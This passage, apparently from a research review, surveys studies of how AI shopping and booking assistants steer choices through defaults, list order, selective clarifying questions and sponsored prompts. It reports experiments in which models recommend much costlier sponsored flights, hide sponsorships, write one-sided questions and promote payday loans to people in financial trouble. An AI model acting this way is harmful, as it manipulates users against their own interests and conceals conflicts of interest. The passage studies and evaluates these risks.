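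Other critics objected to the average itself. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, showed that nearly two-thirds of the effects were below it, because a few very large ones raised it. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, made an exception for defaults. Simonsohn and colleagues called both the original average and the corrected one meaningless. They found that the largest "nudge" of food choices in the data came from a cafeteria where people ate more pasta after the portions were made bigger. They thought that many nudges, including defaults, clearly have real effects, and that averaging them with unrelated interventions hides this.

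Later, larger analyses also point to a small average effect. Tim Kaiser and colleagues analysed 269 earlier meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and similar measures, and found a mean effect of 0.173 before correction for publication bias and 0.063 after it (listed in New Economics Papers, 2025). Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which the corrected effect of nudging was indistinguishable from zero.

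A small average effect protects users less than it seems to. A government department might choose one nudge and apply it once, but an operator can test dozens of layouts on live customers and keep the one that sells the most of Model A. The operator's power is therefore better judged by the best nudge than by the average one. The dispute is still a reason not to assume that every reordered list or highlighted button has a large effect.

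### Two missing experiments

No experiment by Salvi, Matz or their colleagues removes a suitable product from an assistant's answer at random and measures what people then buy, or fills a basket at random and records who approves it. The strongest evidence on defaults comes from forms and hospital software. The case that omission steers choices rests on arithmetic like that in Illustration 1, and research on nudges adds little to it because omission isn't a nudge.

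Both tests would be fairly simple to run. To test omission, researchers would show one group of shoppers Models A, B and C and another group only A and C, with the same descriptions and in a random order. They would compare Model A's share between the groups to see where B's buyers go instead, and record who searched elsewhere to see how many noticed that something was missing. To test defaults, they would compare an empty basket with baskets that already hold Model A or Model B. Participants would have a reason to check their choice if they spent real money on a product they would keep.

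Until someone runs these tests, the 60% and 58% figures are only examples. The true effects in an assistant could be smaller, because many users distrust AI advice, or larger, because a spoken or one-line answer may leave no room for alternatives.

### When an agent does the choosing

When an assistant shops for a user, it first reads a page or data feed that somebody else has arranged, and that arrangement may influence what it chooses. The user can then receive a steered recommendation even if the assistant's operator never intended to steer.

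*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested this with a game that other researchers had run with people. The player chooses one of several baskets, each holding prizes worth different numbers of points. The contents start hidden, and the player pays to uncover them one number at a time. In half the games, the player could first accept or decline a default, which was always the basket with the most prizes in total.

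People ended up with that basket in about 51% of games when it wasn't marked as the default and in 88% when it was. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku behaved much like people when there was no default, but took the default nearly every time when there was one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the default 89–91% of the time, close to the rate for people.

The experiment cleanly tests the effect of silently arranging options, but following the default was usually a good idea. The basket with the most prizes tends to score well, and people earned more with the default than without it. The experiment therefore shows that defaults influenced the models' choices, but not that this made their results worse.

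A second version of the game comes closer to measuring a loss. It opened with a message that suggested a randomly chosen basket and revealed how many of one prize it held. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, and the models 62% to 99%. GPT-4o earned about 171 points without a suggestion, as much as people did, but no more than 159 with one. People still earned 172 with a suggestion. The message mixed arrangement with persuasion, since "it has 8 A prizes" is a reason to pick a basket. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove their sensitivity. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, and a points game is very different from shopping.

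Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, used a more realistic task and some newer models, including Claude Fable 5. They asked twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels and randomised each hotel's rating, price, reviews and place in the list. A hotel listed second was 2.1 percentage points less likely to be recommended than one listed first, and a hotel listed fifth was 3.7 points less likely. With five hotels, the average share is 20%, so the hotel listed first got about 22% of the recommendations and the one listed last just under 19%.

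Baig and colleagues also expressed the advantage of being listed first in dollars. Raising the price from $129 to $249 a night made a recommendation 30.0 points less likely, or about 0.25 points per dollar. At that rate, the first place's average lead of 2.93 points over the four later places was worth about as much as an $11.70 price cut.

The pooled figure averages over large differences between models. Order made almost no difference to most of them, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. If the other four positions split the remaining recommendations equally, it recommended the first hotel about 41% of the time and each of the others about 15%. An operator or booking site could therefore gain a great deal or almost nothing from the order of its list, depending on which model reads it.

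Users are unlikely to learn about the effect of list position by asking the assistant why it chose a hotel. The models gave a reason for each choice, and at most 0.7% of the reasons mentioned position. The models cited rating and price, which also affected the choice. The audit tested only how the models chose among five hotels that the researchers supplied, so it doesn't show what happens to hotels that never reach the model.

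### When platforms and sellers both exploit the agent

The party that arranges the list is often a shopping platform, while sellers write the product descriptions. Affonso simulated a market in which both learn by trial and error what makes an AI agent buy. The agent gives each product a score

$$U_i = \alpha q_i - \beta p_i + B_i$$

where *qᵢ* is the product's quality, *pᵢ* its price and *Bᵢ* the total effect of the agent's biases, such as a bonus for a high position. The weights *α* and *β* determine how much quality and price count. The higher the score, the likelier the agent is to buy the product. The platform decides how far to rank products by quality or by what sellers bid, and the sellers decide how much to bid and how aggressively to tune their descriptions. The platform's part is therefore mostly silent arrangement, and the sellers' part includes persuasion aimed at the agent.

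Affonso measured the benefit to consumers as quality minus price. When only the platform learned to exploit the agent, this benefit fell by 27.0%. When only the sellers learned and the platform ranked by quality, it rose by 9.6%, because the better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on their descriptions. When both learned, it fell by 37.1%. Affonso calls this outcome "tacit collusion" because the two sides never communicated.

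The platform's ranking rule determined whether the sellers' tactics harmed consumers. In a separate test with fixed rules, the tactics still helped consumers when bids made up two-thirds of the ranking, and harmed them only when the platform ignored quality altogether. Human checking reduced the harm, but consumers who overrode half of the agent's picks at random were still 15.1% worse off.

These percentages depend on how biased the agent is, which Affonso assumed on the basis of earlier tests. In the simulation, a product in first place is about 3.7 times as likely to sell as an identical one in fourth place. In the pooled results of the hotel audit, that ratio is only about 1.2. The simulated harm may be realistic for a model like Gemini 2.0 Flash, but is probably too high for most of the models in the audit. When Affonso replaced the agent with one that considered only quality and price,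 the extra harm from the two sides acting together almost disappeared. However, the simulation leaves out the platform's power to keep a product from the agent entirely, which could increase the harm.

Paid placement aimed at agents already exists but is rare. Agents often get information from outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined 101,363 such services that anyone can query and found signs of advertising on 0.57% of them. Most of the ads were links that earn the service a commission on a result it might have returned anyway. Only nine services inserted sponsored items, which can change what the agent receives and in what order. Outside companies usually run these services, so the assistant's operator may know no more about the advertising than the user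 does.

### What people let an agent buy

A default is strongest when the agent needs no approval. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would hand over routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. To find out which purchases people would let an agent make, the researchers asked 15 participants to imagine being particular shoppers. For each of 270 cases involving clothes or hotels, participants could forbid the purchase, ask the agent to confirm first or let it buy automatically.

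In most answers, participants did not let the agent buy automatically, even in the most favourable case, where the product suited the shopper, the price was normal and returns were possible. Across 63 judgments, they let the agent buy in 26, wanted it to ask first in 33 and refused in four. Half of the answers about hotels allowed automatic purchase, compared with a quarter of those about clothes.

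The participants also disagreed with one another a good deal. Some of this disagreement reflected consistent differences between people, since a simple program that had seen 30 to 40 of a person's answers could typically predict about 79% of that person's other decisions on automatic purchase. Two of the 15 participants also helped write the paper, and all 15 were role-playing, so the figures are only a rough guide to where real customers would set their limits.

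The researchers then gave the same cases to sixteen models and told them the user did not want to be disturbed unless necessary. The models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where a participant had not allowed it. Adding a short list of that participant's rules cut this to between 11% and 48%.

The models almost never chose a product priced above the shopper's stated maximum. Below that maximum, price had little effect on their choices unless they were instructed to be cautious. A spending limit would therefore prevent an extravagant purchase, but it would not prevent steering toward more expensive products within the budget, as in Zac and Gal's experiment.

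Each case also involved a single product, so the participants never had to consider whether the agent had passed over a better one. In about half of their answers, they asked the agent to confirm first. That is cautious, but the shopper is still shown a prepared purchase of one product, as in Illustration 2. How much protection this gives depends on how many people approve without looking, which Shimizu and colleagues did not measure.

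## Which questions the assistant asks

An assistant can describe and rank headphones fairly and still recommend the wrong pair, because it ranks them by what it knows about the shopper. It learns much of this by asking *clarifying questions* when a request leaves something open. An operator that chooses these questions also chooses which of the shopper's preferences can affect the recommendation. This is silent arrangement, since asking whether someone cares more about comfort or battery life gives them no reason to buy anything.

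### One question, two shoppers

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, demonstrates the effect with two invented pairs of headphones, which are not the Models A and B of the earlier example. Pair A costs 103 and scores 9 out of 10 on a first attribute, 4 on comfort and 6 on battery life. Pair B costs 114 and scores 4, 10 and 6. Li's question doesn't name the first attribute, but it helps to think of it as quietness. Pair A is then much quieter, and Pair B is much more comfortable.

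Li scores how well a pair suits a shopper with a formula that amounts to

$$U = \frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3}{10} - \frac{\text{extra cost}}{400}$$

where *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the pair's three scores, *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the weights the shopper gives those attributes, and the extra cost is how much more the pair costs than the cheaper one. The three weights add up to 1. Pair B costs 11 more than Pair A, which takes 0.0275 off its total.

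One shopper cares mostly about quiet and has the weights (0.68, 0.22, 0.10). To this shopper, Pair A is worth 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.760, and Pair B is worth 0.525. The other shopper cares mostly about comfort and has the weights (0.22, 0.68, 0.10), so Pair A is worth 0.530 and Pair B is worth 0.801.

Suppose the operator earns a commission on Pair B, and the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Both shoppers truthfully answer "comfort", because both give battery life a weight of only 0.10. The recommendation software has no information about the commission. It has the same products and the same answer for both shoppers, so it recommends Pair B to both. That is right for the shopper who wants comfort but not for the one who wants quiet. An outside auditor who read the conversations couldn't tell which shopper was which, because the conversations are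 identical.

Pair B is a sensible recommendation on this evidence. If the software starts by treating every set of weights as equally likely, the sets that fit the answer "comfort" average one-third for quiet, one-half for comfort and one-sixth for battery life. With those weights, Pair A scores 0.600 and Pair B 0.706. Before the question, the two pairs were nearly tied, at 0.633 and 0.639.

The same reasoning gives the result of the other questions the assistant could have asked:

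| Question | Shopper who wants quiet | Shopper who wants comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort or battery life? | Answers "comfort", gets B | Answers "comfort", gets B |
| Quiet or battery life? | Answers "quiet", gets A | Answers "quiet", gets A |
| Quiet or comfort? | Answers "quiet", gets A | Answers "comfort", gets B |

The operator can therefore get either pair recommended to both shoppers, without anyone lying, by asking about the favoured pair's strength alongside battery life, on which the two pairs don't differ. This can backfire with a shopper who cares most about battery life. If that person answers "battery life" to the first question, the software gives comfort less weight and recommends Pair A. The operator does best to ask about the favoured pair's strength alongside an attribute that few people put first.

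### A test with simulated shoppers

Li then had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, write the questions in 40 cases with the same structure as the headphone example, involving chairs, vacuum cleaners, laptops and tents. Simulated shoppers answered honestly according to hidden weights. The model then made the recommendation in a separate run, where it had no information about the sponsorship and could advise buying nothing.

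When the model writing the questions had a neutral instruction to ask about a useful trade-off, the shopper ended up with the sponsored product in 40% of cases, the same share of cases in which it was the best choice. A mild commercial instruction, which said the platform benefited from one product but told the model to stay helpful, changed nothing. In 39 of the 40 cases, the model still asked about both attributes that mattered.

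Explicitly telling the assistant to ask about the sponsored product's strength and not its rival's raised the share to 70%. That added 12 cases, and in all of them the shopper did worse than with the neutral question, by an average of about 0.18 on a scale where buying nothing is worth 0.24.

A different model made exactly the same recommendations from the same questions and answers, and a simple statistical rule was misled about as often. The problem is therefore missing information, which a better recommender wouldn't fix but a second question can. When Li had the software ask a neutral follow-up wherever the first answer left room for a sizeable loss, the loss almost disappeared, though this worked no better than asking the neutral question first.

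These figures don't show how often real customers would be misled or how much they would lose, because Li invented the shoppers and the payoffs. All the cases come from one template, and the study is a short report by a single author who relied heavily on AI tools to code and draft it. The result for the mild instruction is reassuring, but it covers only one model and one wording. An operator that wants one-sided questions can also explicitly instruct the assistant to ask them.

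### How questions affect real people

Li's simulated shoppers know exactly what they want, but real people partly work it out as they go. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before they could answer. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

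The study is small, but it suggests that an assistant can affect which preferences people form as well as which ones they report. A shopper who doesn't know that headphones differ in how much noise they block won't ask for a pair that blocks more. An operator promoting Model A could have the assistant explain battery life and never mention noise blocking. If the explanation also gave reasons to want a long battery life, it would be partly persuasion.

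Assistants fail to ask useful questions even without a sponsor, so a shopper can't infer from a missing question that someone paid to leave it out. Saracay and colleagues also had five models recommend clothes, films and books to simulated users who began with only a few preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had five turns of conversation to learn them.

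Developers are training models to ask better questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a full profile of a user, generate questions that the profile answers, and remove the answers step by step. They then train a model to ask for the missing information so that it can learn what the user wants. An operator could instead train a model on data about which questions tend to precede a sponsored sale, and the model might learn to ask one-sided questions without any written instruction to do so.

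Answering questions also seems to make people check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or a smart lock. Half received a recommendation immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences and then received a recommendation that followed their answers. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a requirement the researchers had stated in advance. For example, someone who needed a lock installed within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves, then be recommended a lock that was easy to install but would take two weeks to arrive.

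People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. They were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%) than in one it hadn't (43%). They felt better understood but didn't report trusting the assistant more.

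Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because these recommendations suited people's preferences better. The experiment can't separate the effect of this better fit from the effect of being asked. It also had no sponsor or favoured product, so it doesn't measure persuasion or the effect of a commercial arrangement. But it suggests a further risk in Li's example: a shopper who has just asked for comfort and received comfortable headphones may not think to check how much noise they let in.

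### Selling the follow-up question

If a question can change what people buy, advertisers may be willing to pay for it. In *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025) work out how a platform could sell one. All three are researchers at Google, and Psomas is also at Purdue University. In their model, advertisers compete over which follow-up the platform suggests, such as "I am looking for trail running shoes". The user clicks on it or ignores it, and the platform uses that response to sell a single ad slot.

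In their example, someone asks about running shoes. The person may be a beginner or experienced and may run on trails or roads, with all four combinations equally likely. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes and values a sale at $50. It would sell to 90% of experienced trail runners and 30% of beginner trail runners. The other sells road shoes and values a sale at $30. It would sell to 80% of beginner road runners and 40% of experienced road runners.

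If the platform suggests trail shoes, half of users click, and showing them the trail ad is worth 0.6 × $50 = $30 on average. The other half see the road ad, worth 0.6 × $30 = $18, so the suggestion is worth $24 per user. The platform could instead suggest "I am an experienced trail runner". Only a quarter of users would click and see an ad worth $45, and the rest would see a road ad worth $12. That averages $20.25 per user, so the platform suggests trail shoes.

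Bhawalkar and colleagues compare two ways of running the sale. In a joint auction, each advertiser makes one bid, which the platform uses to choose both the question and the ad. The winner pays a price based on the runner-up's bid, and any advertiser whose bid changed the question pays for the loss this caused the others. With separate auctions, advertisers bid first on the question and then on the ad. Separate auctions can work very badly because a question that reveals exactly what a user wants may also attract a close rival, and competition between the two would eliminate the profit. Advertisers then prefer a vaguer question. In one constructed case with 30 types of user, separate auctions pick a useless question and produce about a tenth of the possible value.

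A sponsored question can help users when their request is ambiguous and each likely meaning has an advertiser with a suitable product. The trail runner reaches trail shoes in one click, and the advertiser pays more for the question because that runner is likely to buy. But "value" in this model means only value to advertisers, so the auction doesn't account for what the user gains. A question that led a runner to keep their old shoes would attract no bids. The maker of Li's Pair B, however, might pay well for "comfort or battery life?" The paper says that letting advertisers steer conversations would need great care, and that it doesn't describe any plans at Google.

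Companies have tried simpler versions. In 2024 the AI search company Perplexity began showing follow-up questions labelled "sponsored". The Decoder's *Perplexity AI launches ad program with sponsored follow-up questions* gives the example "How can I use Indeed to enhance my job search?" Perplexity's own software wrote the answers, and sponsors couldn't edit them, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Begins Testing AI Engine Sponsored Ads With Major Brands*. The company started phasing out the ads in 2025. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Pulling Sponsored Answers From AI Platform* quotes an executive saying that users need to believe they are getting the best possible answer.

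By contrast, Amazon shows sponsored prompts in search results and on product pages, and clicking one may open a conversation with its assistant Rufus. Amazon enrols existing ad campaigns automatically and has charged for clicks since 25 March 2026, according to its *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026). Because the prompts lead to information about an advertiser's product, they are closer to ordinary advertising than to a clarifying question. They also seem little used so far. EMARKETER's *Rufus ads open a window into Amazon's AI* cites one seller who got 88 clicks from the prompts, compared with 500,000 from all its Amazon ads.

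An assistant's unsponsored questions can also lead to ads. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*, describes a test in which someone asked which foldable phone to buy. AI Mode listed five phones and asked whether the person used an iPhone or an Android phone. The person said they loved iPhones and asked whether Apple's folding model needed a case. A row of sponsored products followed AI Mode's answer to that question too. Asking about someone's current phone is reasonable, and nothing in the test suggests that Google chose the question for advertisers.

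### "This one, or something else?"

In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) ask how an operator should design a whole series of questions if it cares about something other than what the user wants. They work at Bocconi University, Stanford and Reddit, and did much of the research while at Google. The study is purely theoretical. The assistant in the model makes no arguments, so it can steer users only by how it arranges the options.

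Each question in the model divides the remaining products into groups. The user senses only the average value of each group, picks the best group, and continues until one product is left. The operator knows what it earns from each product but not how much the user would like the product.

*Illustration 3 (invented numbers).* A shopper would value Model A at 6, Model B at 9 and Model C at 0. The assistant asks, "Would you like Model A, or something else?" The other two average 4.5, so the shopper takes Model A, although Model B would have suited them better. If the assistant had asked about Model B first, the shopper would have chosen it.

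An operator that knew these values could use one such question to sell the shopper any product worth at least the overall average, which is 5 here. It could never sell them Model C, because the shopper always picks a group whose average value is at least that of the remaining products, so they can't end up with a product worth less than 5.

In practice the operator doesn't know the values, so a fixed order is risky. Suppose Model C pays the highest commission and Model A the next highest, and the assistant always starts with C. This shopper refuses C, is left with only A and B, and chooses B. The operator would have done better to start with A.

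Banchio and colleagues prove that the best policy is to propose one product at a time in a partly random order, with better odds for the more profitable ones. With *n* products, this guarantees the operator an expected payoff of at least 1/(*n* − 1) of what it could have earned by knowing the user's tastes. That is half with three products and a ninth with ten. No fixed order guarantees any minimum share. These are worst-case guarantees for the operator, so they don't predict how much a real assistant can influence people's choices, and real shoppers can also ask for other options.

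The operator's best policy changes if it can hide products. If users know nothing about the hidden products and have nowhere else to go, the operator should show only the product that earns it the most. If users might leave for something better and the operator can't tell what would satisfy them, it should give every product some chance of appearing, often in a list of several. In the model, the threat of losing users limits how much the operator hides, but only when users have some idea of what they could get elsewhere.

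In an article for Bocconi, Banchio compares the fixed order to a waiter whom some diners will ignore because he always recommends the most expensive dish. He argues that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile, and that this matters for calls to make algorithms transparent. In the model, however, a fixed order hurts the operator's payoff. The operator could also publish the odds of each opening question and keep its guarantee, because the users in the model don't change their behaviour in response. The theorem gives an operator a reason to vary the questions, but little reason to hide how it chooses them or what it earns from the answers.

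## Whether models go along with the operator

An operator that wants one-sided questions or a glowing description of Model A usually has to instruct the model to produce them, and the model may not comply. In Li's test, GPT-6 Sol kept asking balanced questions under a mild commercial instruction and stopped only under an explicit one. Other researchers have tested the conflict between operator and user more directly by giving models a sponsor whose product is worse for the user. Their results matter for steering that depends on the model's judgement, but an operator can delete Model B from the catalogue or sort the list with a fixed rule without the model's cooperation.

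### Why the operator's instructions carry weight

A model receives the system prompt and the user's message as parts of one conversation, so it needs some way to decide between them when they conflict. Current chat models generally give the system prompt priority. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) think this is why a line about sponsors in the system prompt works. (This is Andreas Maier, not the Maier who reanalysed the nudge studies.) They cite a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues to rank the operator's instructions explicitly above the user's.

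The ranking has good uses. Without it, a customer could talk an airline's assistant into a free ticket by typing that the rules had changed. A shoe shop can also reasonably tell its assistant to recommend only shoes it stocks, and a model that refused would be useless to the shop.

Developers also train models to help users and avoid harming them, and some set rules on what operators may ask for. If the system prompt favours a sponsor and the user wants a cheap flight, the model's training to follow the operator conflicts with its training to help the user. A model that recommends the cheap flight is still doing what its developer trained it to do. The operator's instruction may also be vague. A human travel agent told to favour partner airlines would probably do so to break ties, but might hesitate to double a customer's fare.

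### A flight to Mumbai

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models resolve such conflicts. They started from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which hold that a cooperative speaker is truthful, relevant and clear, and gives as much information as the listener needs and no more. Combining these with American advertising rules, they identified seven ways an assistant could put a sponsor first:

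- recommending a sponsored product that costs more
- bringing up a sponsored product when the user has already chosen another
- describing the sponsored product too favourably
- hiding its price
- hiding the sponsorship
- sending the user to a paid service for something the model can do itself
- promoting a harmful product.

No human users took part, so the results show what models say and recommend, not what anyone buys. The figures below come from the paper's first version, published in April 2026, which Wu and colleagues revised in August. The text and tables in the first version disagree in places.

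In the first test, the system prompt made the model a booking assistant for a flight site that had a sponsorship agreement with randomly chosen airlines. A user asked for help getting to Mumbai, and the model could offer two flights with comparable schedules. Wu and colleagues describe the sponsored one as almost twice as expensive. Maier and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with the same prompts, give the fares as $1,200–1,500 for the sponsored flight and $500–700 for the other, so the gap was often wider. The sponsored flight is close to a dominated option, since the user pays much more for little or no benefit.

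Most models recommended the flight anyway in a large share of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time. The test records only which flight the model recommended, not whether it argued for that flight.

On average, models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed wealthier. Wu and colleagues gave each user an occupation and life circumstances that suggested either privilege or disadvantage. According to Maier and colleagues' summary, the average rate was 64.1% for the wealthier users and 48.6% for the poorer ones. Even for poorer users, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 80% of the time and Qwen-3 Next 70%. Only Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus stayed below 30%.

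Reasoning step by step before answering did not consistently make models treat users better. For poorer users, reasoning lowered the rate by 9.0 percentage points on average, but the margin of error was 10.5 points, so it may have had no effect. For wealthier users, it raised the rate by 17.5 points, with a margin of error of 10.4. Reasoning seems to have made models more sensitive to what the customer could afford, which widened the gap between the two groups.

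The effect of model size varied by family. Larger models recommended the sponsored flight less often than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families, and slightly less often in the GPT family. In the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, larger models tended to recommend it more often.

### What the user can afford and what the operator earns

A model might recommend the sponsored flight out of a general habit of following the label, or because it weighs the operator's earnings against the user's loss. To separate these explanations, Wu and colleagues ran the test again with exact figures for the commission and the user's wealth. They expressed what each side gains from a booking as

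$$U_{\text{user}} = V - \frac{c}{w}, \qquad U_{\text{company}} = B + rc$$

Here *V* is what the flight is worth to the user, *c* is its price and *w* is the user's total wealth. *B* is the company's basic profit on a booking, and *r* is the commission rate. In the user's formula, spending $100 counts as a bigger loss for someone with little wealth.

They then supposed that the model gives the user's gain a weight *β* and the company's gain a weight *γ*, and recommends the flight with the higher total, with some randomness. The two flights are worth the same to the user and only one pays a commission, so *V* and *B* cancel out in the comparison. What remains is

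$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right)$$

where *cₛ* is the sponsored fare and *cₙ* the other one. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The constant *α* is the model's general leaning toward the sponsor, before it considers anyone's gain or loss.

Suppose the fares are $1,350 and $600. For a user with $500, the fraction in the middle is −750/500, or −1.5, which lowers the probability if *β* is positive. For a user with $200,000, it is about −0.004 and has almost no effect. A model with a large *γ* would recommend the sponsored flight more often as the commission rose.

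Wu and colleagues found that almost all models generally leaned toward the sponsor, moderately to strongly. Most models also responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent, and for several it was slightly negative. Wu and colleagues note that a model that already recommends the sponsor nearly every time has little room to recommend it more often when the commission rises.

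Maier and colleagues repeated this part with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and their results are easier to read:

| Commission | User has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

The customer's wealth changed the rate by about 80 points, while the commission barely changed it. This model was following the sponsorship label and checking whether the customer could pay, rather than trying to maximize the booking site's earnings.

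Checking what the user can pay gives only limited protection. In a further test by Wu and colleagues, models recommended the expensive flight 21.4% of the time on average when the user could afford only the cheaper one. When the user couldn't afford either flight, the average rose to 31.5%.

The published values of *α* are probably probabilities already. They all lie between 0 and 1, and the value for Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the least compliant models, is 0, which the formula would turn into a 50% rate. Maier and colleagues treat the published values for GPT-3.5 as if they were *α* itself. They put a figure of about 0.85 through the formula to get a rate of 70%, and they call their own estimate of 0.81 a close match for the published 0.86. If 0.86 is a probability, the figure to compare with it is 69%, which the formula gives for their 0.81. The match is then much looser than they suggest,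 though the pattern in the table doesn't depend on it.

### When the user has already chosen

In Wu and colleagues' second test, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. The model could make the booking or first bring up the sponsored flight, which the researchers call *surfacing*. Surfacing changes the choice architecture by adding an option. Describing that option more favourably than the requested flight is persuasion, and leaving out its price or sponsorship is selective omission. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each of these happened in the answers.

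The table gives the rates for five models when they reasoned before answering. In each cell, the first figure is for poorer users and the second for wealthier ones. The last three columns cover only answers that mentioned the sponsored flight.

| Model | Surfaced it | Described it more favourably | Hid the price | Hid the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% / 100% | 93% / 97% | 0% / 0% | 38% / 35% |
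| GPT-5.1 | 94% / 93% | 18% / 43% | 0% / 1% | 84% / 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% / 93% | 3% / 34% | 0% / 0% | 74% / 65% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56% / 69% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 55% / 31% | 55% / 77% | 29% / 0% | 61% / 76% |

Some of the paper's figures conflict, including Claude's surfacing rate, which the text gives as both 28% and 50%. At either rate, Claude interrupted many bookings.

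Wu and colleagues shuffled which airlines were sponsors, so an impartial assistant would describe the sponsored flight as the better one at most half the time, and less often once it considered the price. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight as the better one in about 95% of the answers that mentioned it.

The models hid the price 21% of the time on average, and the high rates came mostly from old or weak models, such as GPT-3.5 at 92%. They hid the sponsorship more often, 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never praised the sponsored flight. But when it mentioned the flight, it almost never said that the airline was a sponsor, so a user would have no way of knowing why a second airline had come up.

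Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers in any model's answers. A developer testing only for accuracy would have found nothing wrong with these answers.

### Unneeded services and harmful loans

In the third set of tests, a student asked for help with a maths problem that current models can solve, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote three study services when the user would benefit. Every model tried to solve the problem instead of just referring the student to a service. But Grok 4.1 Fast also mentioned a sponsored service in 47% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick never did. Reasoning often increased the rate of promotion, from 13% to 74% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

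In the last test, someone in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in at most 1% of its answers. Every other model in this test promoted them in more than 60%, and some did in 100%.

The ranking of the four newest models from the large American companies therefore depends on the situation. GPT-5.1 never advertised to the maths student but readily promoted payday loans, while Claude 4.5 Opus refused to promote the loans but sometimes advertised to the student. An operator or regulator that tested a model in one of these situations would learn little about its behaviour in the others.

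### Whether the models were only following instructions

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the models had instructions to treat some flights as sponsored, so the result shows only that "LLMs follow instructions", which it considers good for safety. It adds that the users never asked about sponsorship, and that a wealthier traveller might sensibly pay more for a better airline.

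The experiments show what models do when an operator asks them to steer users, so it is correct to object that they don't show any company doing this today. The point about better airlines is weaker, because the sponsors were chosen at random and a good airline was as likely to be the cheap option as the expensive one. Users also can't be expected to ask about a deal they have no reason to suspect.

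Obedience also doesn't explain some of the results. In the loan test, the system prompt instructed the model to promote the lenders only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. A model that followed this instruction closely would rarely have recommended a payday loan to someone already in financial trouble.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the flight test with an added instruction to act only for the customer, only for the company, or for both equally. Many models shifted in the instructed direction, but often only partway. For poorer users, DeepSeek-R1 recommended the sponsored flight at least 51% of the time under all three instructions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often with the added instruction than without it in all but one case, and often more than 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer. Without extended reasoning, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended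 it much less often under all three instructions, including the one to serve the company.

Rewording the original system prompt without changing its meaning made no detectable difference, so the high rates don't come from one particular phrase. An operator that wants its assistant to put users first has to test whether an instruction to do so works on the model it uses.

In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 pushed the sponsored books as instructed, and people chose them more often with it than with any other model. This is consistent with Claude declining to promote the flight and the loans, since the books were on average no worse than the rest and the instruction was much stronger. Together, the results suggest that Claude declined because the flight and the loans would hurt the user, not because it avoids selling for operators in general. Model A in the headphone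 case resembles the books, so Claude would probably promote it if an operator asked.

Wu and colleagues' models worked for the booking site, and an agent that acts for the traveller might behave differently. *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) addresses this question. According to Li, Wadi and Ma vary which party a shopping agent acts for. In their subtitle, they call the effect "role-induced sponsorship bias".

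### Repeating the experiments

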